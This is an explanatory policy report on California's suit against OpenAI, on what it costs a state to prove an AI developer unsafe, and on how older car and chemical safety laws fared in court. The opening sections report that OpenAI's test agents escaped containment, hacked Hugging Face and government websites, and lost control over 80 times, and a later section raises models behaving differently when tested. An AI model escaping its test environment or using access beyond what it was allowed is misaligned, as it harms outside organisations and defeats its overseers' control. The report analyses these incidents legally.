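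The state can prove an unlawful practice by showing a violation of almost any other law. It could use SB 53 this way even though the caption does not cite it, for example if the policies that OpenAI allegedly ignored are part of its published framework. But IBTimes UK's account of the claim lists misleading statements and unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and no breach of SB 53. Laws against unauthorised access often require the defendant to have acted knowingly. OpenAI would argue that it did not know what its agents were doing, and the state would respond that OpenAI knew what they were likely to do.

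The remaining word, "unfair", is probably the vaguest legal test in the case. California's appeal courts disagree on what it means in consumer cases. Some weigh the harm a practice does against its usefulness, while others ask whether it conflicts with a policy the legislature has adopted. Either test gives a judge wide discretion.

To win the nuisance claim, the state must show a substantial interference that affected a community or a considerable number of people. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeal court upheld nuisance liability against three companies because they, or businesses they had taken over, had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was hazardous. OpenAI's case also has something in common with older nuisance claims, because a dangerous thing escaped from where its owner was supposed to keep it. The state will have more trouble showing that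 the escape affected enough people, because the known victims so far are organisations, including Hugging Face and Australian government websites. The wider danger that California cites, to power grids, hospitals and banks, is a risk of future harm.

### More than 80 losses of control

California Attorney General Rob Bonta says OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK reports that the company had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents by the time of the lawsuit, and cautions that the higher figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. Bonta was less careful in his public statement, calling the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which could give the impression that the others were comparable.

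The number depends on what OpenAI counts as a loss of control. An agent that opened a forbidden web page and an agent that broke into a government database might each count as one incident. A company that monitors its agents carefully would also find more incidents than one that does not, so the total does not show that OpenAI is worse than its competitors. It is still strong evidence that the July escape was not an isolated event. The total also suggests how much SB 53's reporting duty misses, because if none of these incidents killed or injured anyone, the only category likely to require a report was the disputed one for deception.

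California obtained the figure during an investigation that began in September, but says it has been unable to learn much more. Bonta's office served an investigative subpoena that month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications describing some of the incidents in general terms. It accuses the company of refusing to detail all the incidents it knows about. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and will continue to.

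No court has decided who is right about the subpoenas. Companies commonly object that a subpoena is too broad or asks for trade secrets, so a thin first response does not prove obstruction. The dispute does show that outside experts can do little without records. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) reports that Bonta announced plans in 2025 to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's new AI laws. They could interpret an escaped agent's logs, but only after the state obtained them. Suing gives the state stronger tools, because it can then question witnesses under oath and ask a judge to order OpenAI to produce documents.

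### The orders California wants

The state seeks civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation, a small fraction of SB 53's maximum of $1 million. It also wants OpenAI to return money or property gained through unfair competition, give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and end the alleged nuisance. The injunction the state requests would require OpenAI to install monitoring systems and secure its testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

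This request is more modest than those in the suits to halt AI development, and a court could enforce it more easily. A judge would still have to specify what "secure" requires, such as which connections to block and how quickly a person must respond to an alert. OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards since July, and may argue that an order is no longer needed. The state could point to the September escape, which happened after some of those improvements.

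California may also find it easier than a private claimant to obtain a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before the case is decided. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), the state's supreme court held that if a public body seeks to stop a violation of a law that expressly allows injunctions, and shows that it will probably win, courts presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut this presumption by showing that the order would cause it grave or irreparable harm. The UCL expressly allows injunctions, so the presumption could help Bonta if he asks for a preliminary one.

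Pusateri told the Associated Press that California seemed to be targeting OpenAI alone for a problem that all the leading developers have found. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI has published, and to its new system for identifying agents that depart from the company's instructions or goals. His objection to being singled out is partly fair, since Anthropic and Meta have disclosed hacks by their own systems. But it is a weak legal defence, because a state does not normally have to sue everyone at once. It may even help California, since a problem that every major developer has encountered is easier to describe as foreseeable.

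### Why the state may have preferred older laws

SB 53 did not cover the hack, which is the obvious reason for California's choice, but remedies may be just as important. SB 53 lets the attorney general seek penalties from a developer but does not provide for an order to make it change how it tests models. Such orders are available under the UCL and nuisance law. Even if the hack had been reportable under SB 53, a state that wanted OpenAI to rebuild its testing environments would have had good reason to use the older laws as well.

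The choice does not show that SB 53 is too vague to enforce. No court has refused to apply it, and the allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex, the dispute that most directly concerned unclear wording, does not seem to have reached court. The act may also have influenced OpenAI's behaviour without a lawsuit, for instance by making it more careful about what it publishes. The state could still try to add a claim under SB 53 if it finds evidence that OpenAI broke its published framework.

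The case is evidence that prosecutors are willing to use very general standards when a more specific law is inadequate, but it doesn't yet show whether those standards will work. "Unfair" and "unreasonable" are at least as open-ended as anything in SB 53, but courts have spent decades applying them to other industries, and Bonta was able to sue four months after the hack. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) puts the filing at 31 pages, and everything in it remains an allegation. If OpenAI settled before a judge decided what safe testing requires, other developers would learn what California was willing to accept but not what the law requires.

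## What does it cost to prove that an AI developer was unsafe?

California needed 31 pages to accuse OpenAI of testing dangerous models carelessly. To prove it, the state will need the company's records, engineers who can interpret them, expert witnesses, and lawyers who can work on the case for several years.

Governments rarely publish what a single lawsuit costs them, but The New York Times has disclosed some of its legal spending. It sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement at the end of 2023, and told its shareholders that it spent $10.8 million on generative AI litigation in 2024. The case did not reach trial that year.

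### From subpoena to trial

The first cost is the investigation. California's attorney general can subpoena documents and testimony before suing, but a company can refuse parts of a subpoena it considers too broad, and the state must then ask a judge to order compliance. The state's lawyers are at a disadvantage in this dispute because they have to describe records they have never seen. California and OpenAI were already disputing subpoenas before the state sued.

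Disputes over evidence continue after a suit begins. In the New York Times case, news organisations wanted to search users' ChatGPT conversations, and OpenAI objected that this would invade their privacy. In November 2025, a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over 20 million anonymised conversations. OpenAI challenged the order, but a district judge upheld it in January 2026, two years after the suit began.

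Someone then has to read the documents. Nicholas Pace and Laura Zakaras of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, studied 57 cases in *Where the Money Goes* (2012) and found that large companies spent a median of $1.8 million per case on producing electronic documents. Review by lawyers accounted for 73% of the spending. Software now does more of this work, so the cost per document has probably fallen, but cases involve more documents. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, told MLex (2026) that even seemingly simple cases now involve "terabytes and terabytes of data". An AI case could easily produce that much, since hundreds of agents working for two and a half days leave very long logs.

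Getting access to the model adds a cost that most product cases don't have. A state that sues over a car can buy the same car and test it. To find out what an AI agent could do in July, the state's expert may need the exact version, with the same tools and instructions and perhaps with its safeguards removed. The company has good reason not to hand over the weights, because someone might steal them. So the expert would probably work on the company's machines, under a court order that limits what she can copy or disclose.

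This arrangement can go wrong. The news organisations suing OpenAI searched its training data on virtual machines the company had set up for them. In November 2024, they told the court that they had spent more than 150 hours searching and that OpenAI's engineers had accidentally erased some of their work. OpenAI blamed a change that the news organisations had asked it to make to the machines.

Running a courtroom costs California courts about $1,000 an hour, according to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). A trial of 20 six-hour days would therefore cost the courts about $120,000, much less than the lawyers and experts cost.

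The budget below is hypothetical. It assumes that a state spends three years on a case against a frontier developer.

| Cost | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| State lawyers and investigators | Six people for three years, at $200,000 each per year | $3.6 million |
| Document storage and review | One million documents at $1.50 each | $1.5 million |
| Secure access to models, and testing | 4,000 hours of engineers' time at $250 | $1 million |
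| Expert witnesses | 800 hours at $1,000, plus 2,000 hours of support at $300 | $1.4 million |
| Trial preparation, transcripts and travel | Lump sum | $0.5 million |
| Total | | $8 million |

An appeal would add to this. So would an opponent that contests every request for documents.

### What California has budgeted

In August 2025, the California Department of Justice, which the attorney general runs, estimated that SB 53 would cost it $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million each year after that. The money would pay for eight staff (attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries) and outside consultants. The department told an Assembly committee that it would need new funding to cover these costs.

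Legislators later assigned the job of receiving incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, but the department's estimate hardly changed. The governor's proposed 2026–27 budget would give the department eight positions and $2.2 million, and $2.1 million a year after that, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The budget would give the emergency office two positions and $618,000.

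At $2.1 million a year, the whole SB 53 unit would cost $6.3 million over three years. The hypothetical case above would cost more than that, leaving nobody to check whether other developers had followed their frameworks. The department can move lawyers from elsewhere for an important case, but it then has fewer for its other work.

In the same budget, the department asked for $1.1 million a year and three positions to pursue illegal online gambling. It expected to litigate one or two cases at a time, each lasting about three years, so each case would cost between $1.7 million and $3.3 million. A suit against a frontier developer would probably cost more, because the defendant has more money and the technical questions are harder.

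California plans to spend more on some other complex litigation. Eichelberger (2026) reports that the department requested $4.1 million for 16 temporary antitrust positions, rising to $8.6 million for 34 positions the following year. A bill to build the department's AI expertise would cost an estimated $3.8 million in its first year and $7 million in the next, according to the California Legislature. The California Legislative Analyst's Office's *Fiscal Impact Estimate Report* (2026) estimates that a frontier AI commission proposed in a ballot measure would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, generally covered by fees and penalties paid by the companies.

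One source of money for consumer protection cases is running low. Penalties under the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) go into a fund that the attorney general can use for more investigations and prosecutions. The state borrowed $280 million from this fund over two years for its general budget. The Senate committee's agenda projects that the balance will fall from $216 million in mid-2025 to $1.9 million in mid-2027. The state is due to repay the loans around 2027–28.

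### What experts charge

The best public figures on what expert witnesses cost a government come from the FTC. It spent $82.5 million on them in the five fiscal years to September 2020, on average more than twice what it had budgeted, according to MLex's *US FTC expert witness costs consistently higher than anticipated* (2021). Most of the money went to competition cases, where economists estimate how a merger would affect prices. These cases resemble AI safety cases in that the court has to predict what will happen if it does not intervene.

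Estimates for individual matters ranged from $200,000 to slightly more than $1 million. The largest was for the merger of the pharmacy chains Walgreens and Rite Aid, which the FTC investigated for nearly two years and never took to court. Even when one of the agency's own economists testified against a merger of medical groups in North Dakota, it expected to pay an outside firm $298,611 to help him.

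The cost depends partly on the defendant. Bruce Hoffman, who used to run the FTC's competition bureau, told MLex that the other side might "come up with six experts", which could force the agency to hire several of its own.

Overspending on experts "challenged the agency’s ability to pursue meritorious cases", according to the FTC Office of Inspector General's *Audit of FTC Resources and Support for Expert Witness Contracting Officer Representatives* (2023). The competition bureau's annual spending on experts was hard to plan for, ranging from $6.3 million to $19.1 million between 2018 and 2022. The FTC has since required a budget for each case and made more use of its own experts, including in 18 competition cases between 2022 and 2025. But the Inspector General's *FY 2025 Report on the FTC's Top Management and Performance Challenges* (2026) still listed planning for expert costs as a problem,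 partly because the agency cannot predict which defendants will settle.

The FTC paid experts an average of more than $750 an hour, according to a 2019 audit that MLex cites. Leading AI researchers can charge far more. Elon Musk's lawyers paid Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, $5,000 an hour to testify against OpenAI, according to ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). At that rate, 20 hours of work would cost $100,000. California's justice department asked for that much a year for expert consultants when the state considered a bill on children's use of AI in 2025, according to the California Legislature's *Analysis Addendum* (2025).

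A state could hire a less famous expert, but few people understand frontier models well, and many of them work for the developers, own shares in them or hope to work for them later.

### How judges screen experts

The state may pay for an expert whose testimony a judge then excludes. In federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence allows expert testimony only if the witness is qualified and the opinion is relevant and reliable. Since 2023, the rule has explicitly required the side offering the expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets these conditions.

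The leading case is *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which two families blamed a morning sickness drug for their children's birth defects. The Supreme Court told judges to look at the expert's method and suggested several things to consider:

- whether anyone can test the method, and has done so;
- whether other scientists have reviewed and published it;
- how often it gives wrong answers;
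- whether there are standards for carrying it out;
- whether scientists in the field generally accept it.

An expert does not have to satisfy every factor. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court said that judges could apply the factors flexibly and that experts may also rely on experience. But that experience has to support the particular conclusion. The Court upheld the exclusion of a qualified tyre engineer because his method for deciding why one tyre had burst was unreliable. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), it said that a judge may exclude an opinion when there is "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the conclusion.

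California has its own test for expert testimony, set out in *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), which matters more for the suits against OpenAI in the state's courts. Sargon, a small maker of dental implants, accused the university of botching a clinical trial. Sargon's expert assumed that the company would have become one of the industry's leaders, and estimated its lost profits at between $220 million and $1.2 billion. Its profit in 1998 had been about $101,000. The California Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the estimate as speculation.

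Under *Sargon*, a judge can exclude an expert's opinion if it is based on material of a kind that experts do not reasonably rely on, if the material does not support the expert's reasoning, or if the opinion is speculative. The judge must not choose between competing opinions just because one is more persuasive, since that choice belongs to whoever decides the facts at trial.

In a UCL case brought by the state, the judge also decides the facts, because the California Supreme Court held in *Nationwide Biweekly v. Superior Court* (2020) that there is no right to a jury. Judges usually worry less about weak evidence when no jury will hear it. The judge might well admit doubtful testimony from an AI expert and then give it little weight.

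### Expert evidence in *Musk v. OpenAI*

Musk accused OpenAI of betraying a promise to remain a nonprofit. He wanted Russell to tell the jury about the dangers of AI, and OpenAI asked the judge to exclude him. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on four opinions:

| Russell's opinion | Ruling |
|---|---|
| AI is a powerful and transformative technology. | Admitted |
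| Without more investment and progress in understanding and controlling it, AI presents substantial risks of misuse, systemic effects and malfunction. | Admitted |
| Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue artificial general intelligence despite the risks. | Admitted |
| If no one adequately addresses the risks, they could become catastrophic. | Excluded |

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers did not doubt Russell's qualifications, since he had studied AI for nearly 50 years. She excluded his fourth opinion because he had supported it with other people's estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. OpenAI said he had not analysed these estimates, and Musk's side confirmed that Russell did not adopt them as his own. The judge wrote that an expert cannot simply be a "conduit" for what other people have said out of court. She also thought unsupported probabilities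 of extinction were likely to prejudice the jury unfairly.

The ruling leaves room to prove a catastrophic risk in court. An expert who had worked out her own estimate could avoid the first objection, but would have to defend her method. The same order shows that a method can be fairly rough. Musk's damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, had estimated that Musk's contributions accounted for 50% to 75% of OpenAI's value. The judge let him testify because he had explained how he reached the figure, starting with Musk's share of OpenAI's early funding. She said the question was whether his method was unreliable or lacked enough facts, not whether she agreed with him.

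OpenAI also objected that Russell had offered no opinion on its own safety practices. The judge dismissed this because the case was about OpenAI's charitable commitments, and ABC News reports that she later told the lawyers it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". The objection would be much more serious in a case about safety. A state suing over a particular test could not win with an expert who spoke only about AI in general. eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* points out a similar gap even in Musk's trial, where Russell described the dangers well but did not show that OpenAI had broken a specific commitment.

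The state courts hearing the cases against OpenAI do not have to follow this order, but it is a useful warning to nonprofits and attorneys general who quote executives' estimates of the risk of catastrophe. A judge can usually admit a company's own statements as evidence against it, but an expert who merely repeats them adds nothing.

### What an AI expert can show

No one knows the error rate of predictions that a model will contribute to a catastrophe, because no one has a record of such predictions and their outcomes. But much useful evidence does not depend on predicting a catastrophe.

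An expert can use an escaped agent's logs to reconstruct how it left its test environment, which warnings appeared and how long a person took to respond. This is ordinary forensic work, and other experts can check it against the same logs.

She can also test the model and report the result. Suppose an agent escapes from a copy of the company's test environment in 30 out of 100 attempts. The 95% confidence interval for the true escape rate in that copy is roughly 21% to 39%, so this part of her evidence has a known margin of error. Her conclusions about the outside world are less certain, because the copy may be easier to escape from than the original, or the model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. A judge could admit the measurement but exclude her claim that one escape in ten would lead to a disaster, since the measurement does not support it.

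A third kind of evidence compares the company with its competitors. If every other major developer disconnects its agents from the internet during hacking tests, an expert can testify to that from experience, as a surgeon can testify about what other surgeons do. The company can reply that practice varies, or that its approach was safer in other ways. Judges are familiar with this kind of dispute, and neither side needs to estimate the probability of extinction.

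A state can save money by choosing claims that require fewer experts. It needs few, if any, to prove that a company broke a promise of constant oversight. To prove that a model posed a material risk of mass death, it needs several expensive experts, who may never testify, and the company will hire others to contradict them.

### Nineteen years of lead paint

The lead-paint case, *People v. ConAgra*, shows how long a public nuisance suit can last. Santa Clara County sued the manufacturers in March 2000, and cities and other counties later joined. A trial court dismissed the case in 2003, and an appeal court revived the nuisance claim in 2006. The two sides then spent years disputing whether the governments could hire private lawyers paid only if they won. The California Supreme Court allowed such arrangements in 2010, as long as the governments' own lawyers kept control of the case.

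The 2013 trial lasted only a few weeks. The judge ordered three companies (ConAgra, NL Industries and Sherwin-Williams) to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for removing lead paint from homes. In 2017 the appeal court limited the order to houses built before 1951, which cut the amount to about $409 million. The companies settled in July 2019 for $305 million.

The case was a success in that the public got $305 million and, because of the arrangement with private lawyers, taxpayers did not have to finance most of the litigation in advance. But the companies did not settle until 19 years after Santa Clara County sued. The houses were still standing by then, whereas an AI company would have replaced the model in dispute many times over, and an order about how to test it would be useless.

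The governments in the paint case also had an easier scientific question to answer than an AI claimant would, because doctors had known for decades that lead poisons children. The governments spent most of the lawsuit arguing about law and responsibility. A government can also lose after a long lawsuit, as the United States did in the 1980s when it sued General Motors over the brakes in its cars.

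### Would the penalties cover the cost?

Suppose a state has a 40% chance of winning the hypothetical case that costs it $8 million. In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyers, so the state has to recover its costs from the penalties. To break even on average, it needs penalties of $20 million if it wins ($8 million ÷ 0.4).

- At SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation: 20 violations.
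- At the UCL's maximum of $2,500 per violation: 8,000 violations.

A state that could prove only one violation of SB 53 would have an expected award of $400,000, a twentieth of what it spent.

Twenty violations of SB 53 might be hard to find, unless a judge counted each day of a continuing violation separately. Finding 8,000 violations of the UCL may be easier, because courts can count each misleading communication separately. When California sued Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, the trial judge counted more than 275,000 violations of the UCL and a related false advertising law, and fined the company $1,250 for each. An appeal court reduced the total from $344 million to $302 million in 2022, because the state had not proved what the company's sales staff said to doctors in person.

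That method works for safety claims on a website that millions of people visit, but it is much less helpful for a hack. California would have to identify thousands of separate unlawful acts by OpenAI's agents, or persuade the judge to count each file or account the agents touched as a separate act.

The penalties are also small for the companies that would pay them. A company with revenue of $40 billion a year takes in $1 million in about 13 minutes, and $20 million in less than four and a half hours. If releasing a model a week early raised that week's revenue by 1%, the company would gain about $7.7 million. A company that cared only about money would accept a $1 million penalty for that gain, even if it were certain to be caught.

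An advantage of fixed penalties is that a state can collect them without proving how much money people lost. The FTC often has to show those losses when it seeks refunds for consumers. The FTC Office of Inspector General describes a settlement over abusive videos on a pornography site in which the FTC obtained no money for the victims because it could not quantify their losses. A state can collect a penalty for each violation even if the people exposed to a dangerous AI experiment have no losses that a court can measure.

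### Why states sue anyway

Money is often the least important thing attorneys general want from a case. An injunction that made OpenAI rebuild its test environments could be worth more than $8 million to the public. If it made an attack causing $1 billion in damage one percentage point less likely, the expected benefit would be $10 million.

A case can also deter other developers, who see what the state objected to and what its investigators found, and who know that their own engineers might have to testify next. The disruption and publicity deter them more than the size of the penalty does. Publicity also matters to attorneys general, most of whom are elected, so a prominent case may get money that a more useful but less prominent one does not.

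The third reason is precedent. A ruling on what counts as a proper safeguard would make every later case cheaper, because the next state would not have to argue the point from scratch. But in California, only the decisions of appeal courts bind other judges, so a state that wants a precedent must also pay for an appeal.

A win can help other claimants more directly. In *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), the US Supreme Court accepted that a defendant that has fully contested an issue and lost may be unable to contest it again against someone else. If a judge found that OpenAI's testing was inadequate, plaintiffs elsewhere might not have to prove it again. States that have spent nothing would benefit too, so each state has an incentive to let another go first. The eight states that sued OpenAI together in October could share experts and research, but each will have to pay for its own proceedings.

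### When the two sides settle

Most civil cases settle, because a settlement saves both sides the cost of a trial. The usual economic model, which goes back to William Landes's "An Economic Analysis of the Courts" (1971), compares the least the plaintiff would accept with the most the defendant would pay.

Suppose a judgment against a developer would be worth $100 million, and a trial would cost the state $8 million and the company $20 million. The state thinks it has a 40% chance of winning, and the company thinks the state's chance is 30%.

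- The state expects $40 million from a trial, minus $8 million in costs, so it would accept anything above $32 million.
- The company expects to lose $30 million, plus $20 million in costs, so it would pay anything up to $50 million.

Any figure between $32 million and $50 million leaves both better off. Now suppose that the state puts its chance at 60% and the company at 10%. The state wants at least $52 million and the company will pay no more than $30 million, so they go to trial. In general, a deal is possible only if

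(state's estimate − company's estimate) × value of the judgment < state's costs + company's costs.

In the second example, the left side is $50 million and the right side is $28 million.

AI cases are likely to produce large disagreements of this kind. In a car accident case, lawyers on both sides can look up what juries have awarded for similar injuries. No court has yet decided what safe testing of a frontier model requires, so each side can believe its own experts. Exchanging documents usually narrows the disagreement because both sides then see the same evidence, but two experts can read the same logs and still disagree about how dangerous the model was. A ruling on whether the experts may testify could narrow it further. If the judge excluded the state's main witness, both sides would probably lower their estimates of the state's chances of winning.

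The model counts only money, but other concerns could make a settlement easier. A company might care more about avoiding a court order than about the penalty, and the state might prefer better safeguards to a larger award. They could then agree on specific changes to testing, with a small payment and no admission of fault. But a company facing lawsuits from many states may worry that settling with one will encourage the rest.

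### Defence costs and small firms

Companies often spend more on these cases than the state does. They have to find the documents, check them for legally protected material, and take engineers away from their work to testify. A company can also use its greater wealth to raise the state's costs by contesting every request and hiring more experts. In Musk's case, the judge complained that both sides had "repeatedly over-litigated", according to Gizmodo's *Judge Accuses Elon Musk and Sam Altman of 'Gamesmanship' in Court*.

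Opponents of AI safety laws often say that such costs hurt small firms most. The reasoning is sound, because much of the cost of a lawsuit does not depend on the defendant's size. An $8 million defence would take 1.6% of a year's revenue from a company with revenue of $500 million and 0.02% from one with $40 billion, but it would bankrupt a start-up with $5 million.

That start-up has little to fear from SB 53, however, because its revenue is far below the threshold for penalties and it would struggle to reach the computing threshold of 10^26 operations. Training a model with that much computing would take about 70 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100s running at 40% of their top speed, or roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. Newer chips make it cheaper, but any company that can afford such a training run has enough money for a lawyer too.

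The argument is stronger for a company just above the revenue threshold. A developer with $600 million in revenue might be losing more than that each year while competing with far richer companies, and it would need much the same legal staff as they do.

Small firms also have more reason to worry about the general laws that states have used against OpenAI. The UCL and public nuisance law have no revenue threshold, and their vaguer wording makes it more expensive for a lawyer to work out what a client can safely do. An attorney general with a small budget will probably prefer to sue a large company, because a win would affect more people, but might choose a small one because it cannot afford to fight. A state that wants to spare small firms the cost of litigation would therefore do better to exempt them clearly than to let the attorney general decide whom to sue.

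## What happened when older safety laws were hard to prove?

In the 1960s and 1970s, legislators passed broad safety laws for cars, chemicals and workplaces. Regulators have had half a century to learn what it takes to prove a case under them. Some of these laws became almost unusable, while others with wording just as open-ended led to regular recalls and convictions.

### Crash-test dummies and the meaning of "objective"

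The US National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 required a new regulator, now the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to set standards for new cars. Each standard had to be "practicable", meet the need for safety, and be "stated in objective terms".

In 1971, NHTSA ordered carmakers to fit restraints that would protect occupants without any action on their part, which in practice meant airbags. A car would pass if the forces on the dummies inside it stayed low enough in staged crashes, including a head-on collision with a barrier at 30 miles per hour. Chrysler, Ford and other manufacturers asked the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Michigan and neighbouring states, to overturn the order.

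Carmakers lost most of their arguments in *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972). The Sixth Circuit held that NHTSA could require technology the industry was still developing. It also accepted the agency's preference for airbags over seat belts, since only 20% to 30% of people wore a lap belt. But it rejected the agency's crash-test dummy because it was not objective.

The court defined "objective" strictly, with three requirements. A test must produce identical results when repeated under exactly the same conditions. A rational procedure must settle whether the car complies. And the answer must be based on measuring instruments, not on anyone's opinion.

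The dummy failed because its specification was too imprecise. Its neck could be very stiff or very flexible, which changed the forces on its head, and the chest and head could also vary. Two companies could follow the specification exactly, crash the same model of car and get different results. The specification came from an engineering society, whose own committee said that it described a research tool and should be used only as a guide.

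NHTSA knew about the problem. It promised not to penalise a carmaker for failing the agency's test if the company had passed its own properly conducted test and differences between the dummies explained the conflicting results. The court called this promise "illusory" because officials would still have to judge whether the company had tested properly and why the results differed.

A test can be objective in this sense and still measure the wrong thing. The judges did not decide whether the dummy was a good guide to human injuries. A dummy with a solid steel neck would give very consistent readings that show little about what happens to a person.

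Judge William Miller dissented on this point. He thought an "objective" standard only had to be measurable, and that the government could require carmakers to help develop the test. He warned that the ruling would indefinitely delay a device that could save lives. NHTSA fixed the fault the next year by specifying a better dummy. But airbags did not become compulsory in all new cars until the 1998 model year, mostly because of later political and legal disputes.

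The legal scholars Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst write in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017) that the ruling had an immediate side effect. It left carmakers with the option of fitting a device that stopped a car from starting until people in the front seats had fastened their belts. Drivers hated it, and in 1974 Congress barred NHTSA from requiring it.

NHTSA lost six of the ten court cases about its rules between 1968 and 1978. Mashaw and Harfst say judges wanted real-world evidence that a new technology was feasible, but little existed because few cars had the technology yet. By the mid-1980s, NHTSA had largely given up writing rules and turned to recalling defective vehicles, which the courts had made much easier.

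### A significant number of broken wheels

The 1966 act required manufacturers to tell owners about any safety-related "defect", which it defined as including "any defect in performance, construction, components, or materials". This circular definition was vaguer than anything in the airbag standard. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, made it workable in *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), a case about pickup trucks that lawyers call "Wheels".

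Wheels were breaking on trucks that General Motors (GM) had sold in the early 1960s. GM blamed owners for overloading them, often with large camper bodies, and said that a wheel was not defective if it failed only when an owner ignored the instructions. But the trial judge had ruled that a large number of failures proved a defect, whatever had caused them.

The appeals court took a position between the two. A part is defective if a significant number of them fail in normal operation, including overloading and neglect that a manufacturer should expect. If the part is supposed to last as long as the vehicle, the government only has to show a significant number of failures. The manufacturer must then prove that owners abused their vehicles in gross and unforeseeable ways. The government does not have to identify an engineering fault.

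"Significant" is also a vague word. The court said it meant more than a trivial number, and that whether a number was significant depended on how often the part failed, how often comparable parts failed, and how much the part mattered to safety. The government had sworn statements from 160 owners about 436 broken wheels, and its statistician projected that it could have found 1,503. If GM had fitted the wheels to about 200,000 trucks, as it claimed, the projected total was fewer than one wheel in 500. GM did not deny that the number of failures was significant.

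Some of the owners' statements described very heavy loads, so the court sent the case back for a trial at which GM could try to prove gross abuse. GM now had the harder job, because few owners keep a record of everything their truck has carried, and whichever side had to reconstruct those loads would probably lose.

### Why the government lost the brake case

In 1983, the government tried a similar approach against GM's 1980 "X-cars", a range of compact cars. It said their rear wheels locked too early when drivers braked, which made the cars spin. Twelve drivers testified in court and another 41 in depositions, and NHTSA said it had received more than 4,000 complaints. The trial took 113 days. GM won in 1987, and the same appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the result in *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1988).

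Unlike a broken wheel, a skid may not be a failure of the car, because cars also skid on wet roads, on worn tyres or when the driver brakes too hard. More than 80% of the reported skids happened on wet, snowy or icy roads. The government therefore had to prove that the wheels had locked earlier than they should have, which the drivers could not judge. GM and NHTSA tested 302 X-cars and 528 other cars, and found that the X-cars were no more likely to lock their rear wheels. None of the tests reproduced what the drivers had described.

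The number of complaints was also unreliable. In January 1983, NHTSA gave television networks a film of an X-car spinning out of control, without explaining that it had set up the test to make the car skid. About 53 million people saw it. GM and NHTSA received more reports of skidding in the next two weeks than in the previous three and a half years. Before the broadcast, they had received 124 complaints about the 611,651 cars still in dispute, a rate similar to the rate for other cars NHTSA had investigated without finding a defect.

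Mashaw and Harfst say that NHTSA's recall power survived this expensive defeat intact. They read the decision narrowly, to mean that if a braking problem is common to the whole industry, NHTSA should write a rule about it instead of calling one company's cars defective. Manufacturers have rarely fought a recall in court since. One reason is publicity. A former NHTSA lawyer whom they quote thought GM had lost sales because of the X-car case, even though it won.

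Recalls for defects rose from an average of 6.6 million vehicles a year in 1966–85 to about 15 million a year over the next three decades. It is doubtful that this made driving much safer. Mashaw and Harfst cite a 2008 federal survey in which vehicle failure accounted for only 2.4% of accidents. They also cite an econometric study by Yong-Kyun Bae and Hugo Benitez Silva suggesting that recalling a model reduces its accidents by about 10%, so recalls may still be worthwhile for those cars.

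Mashaw and Harfst, in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), blamed the legal environment for NHTSA's shift from writing rules to ordering recalls. The agency favored recalls because it could prove those cases more easily, even though requiring safer designs could have prevented more deaths. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by pursuing missing documents instead of dangerous testing if missing documents were much easier to prove.

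### Ten years of work on asbestos

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let the Environmental Protection Agency restrict a chemical that presented "an unreasonable risk of injury to health or the environment". But the agency had to use the "least burdensome" requirements that would give adequate protection, and had to support its decision with substantial evidence.

The EPA started work on asbestos in 1979, and in 1989 it ordered a phased ban on almost all products containing asbestos. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, overturned most of the ban.

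The court accepted that asbestos was dangerous. It objected mainly that the EPA had compared a ban with doing nothing, and had not worked out what milder measures, such as warning labels or exposure limits for workers, would achieve. To justify a ban, the agency had to show for each product that every less burdensome option was inadequate. It also had to consider the dangers of substitutes, and the judges faulted it for not studying whether cars with asbestos-free brakes would have more crashes.

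The court also thought some of the bans were absurdly expensive. By the EPA's figures, banning asbestos pipe would save three lives over 13 years, at a cost of $43 million to $76 million per life. The court remarked that swallowed toothpicks would kill more than twice as many people in that time as the EPA expected to save by banning asbestos pipe, shingles and roof coatings.

The agency did not restrict another existing chemical under the same section until 2019, when it banned consumer sales of a toxic paint stripper. It had spent ten years on one of the best-understood poisons and lost, so it had little reason to try again where the evidence was weaker.

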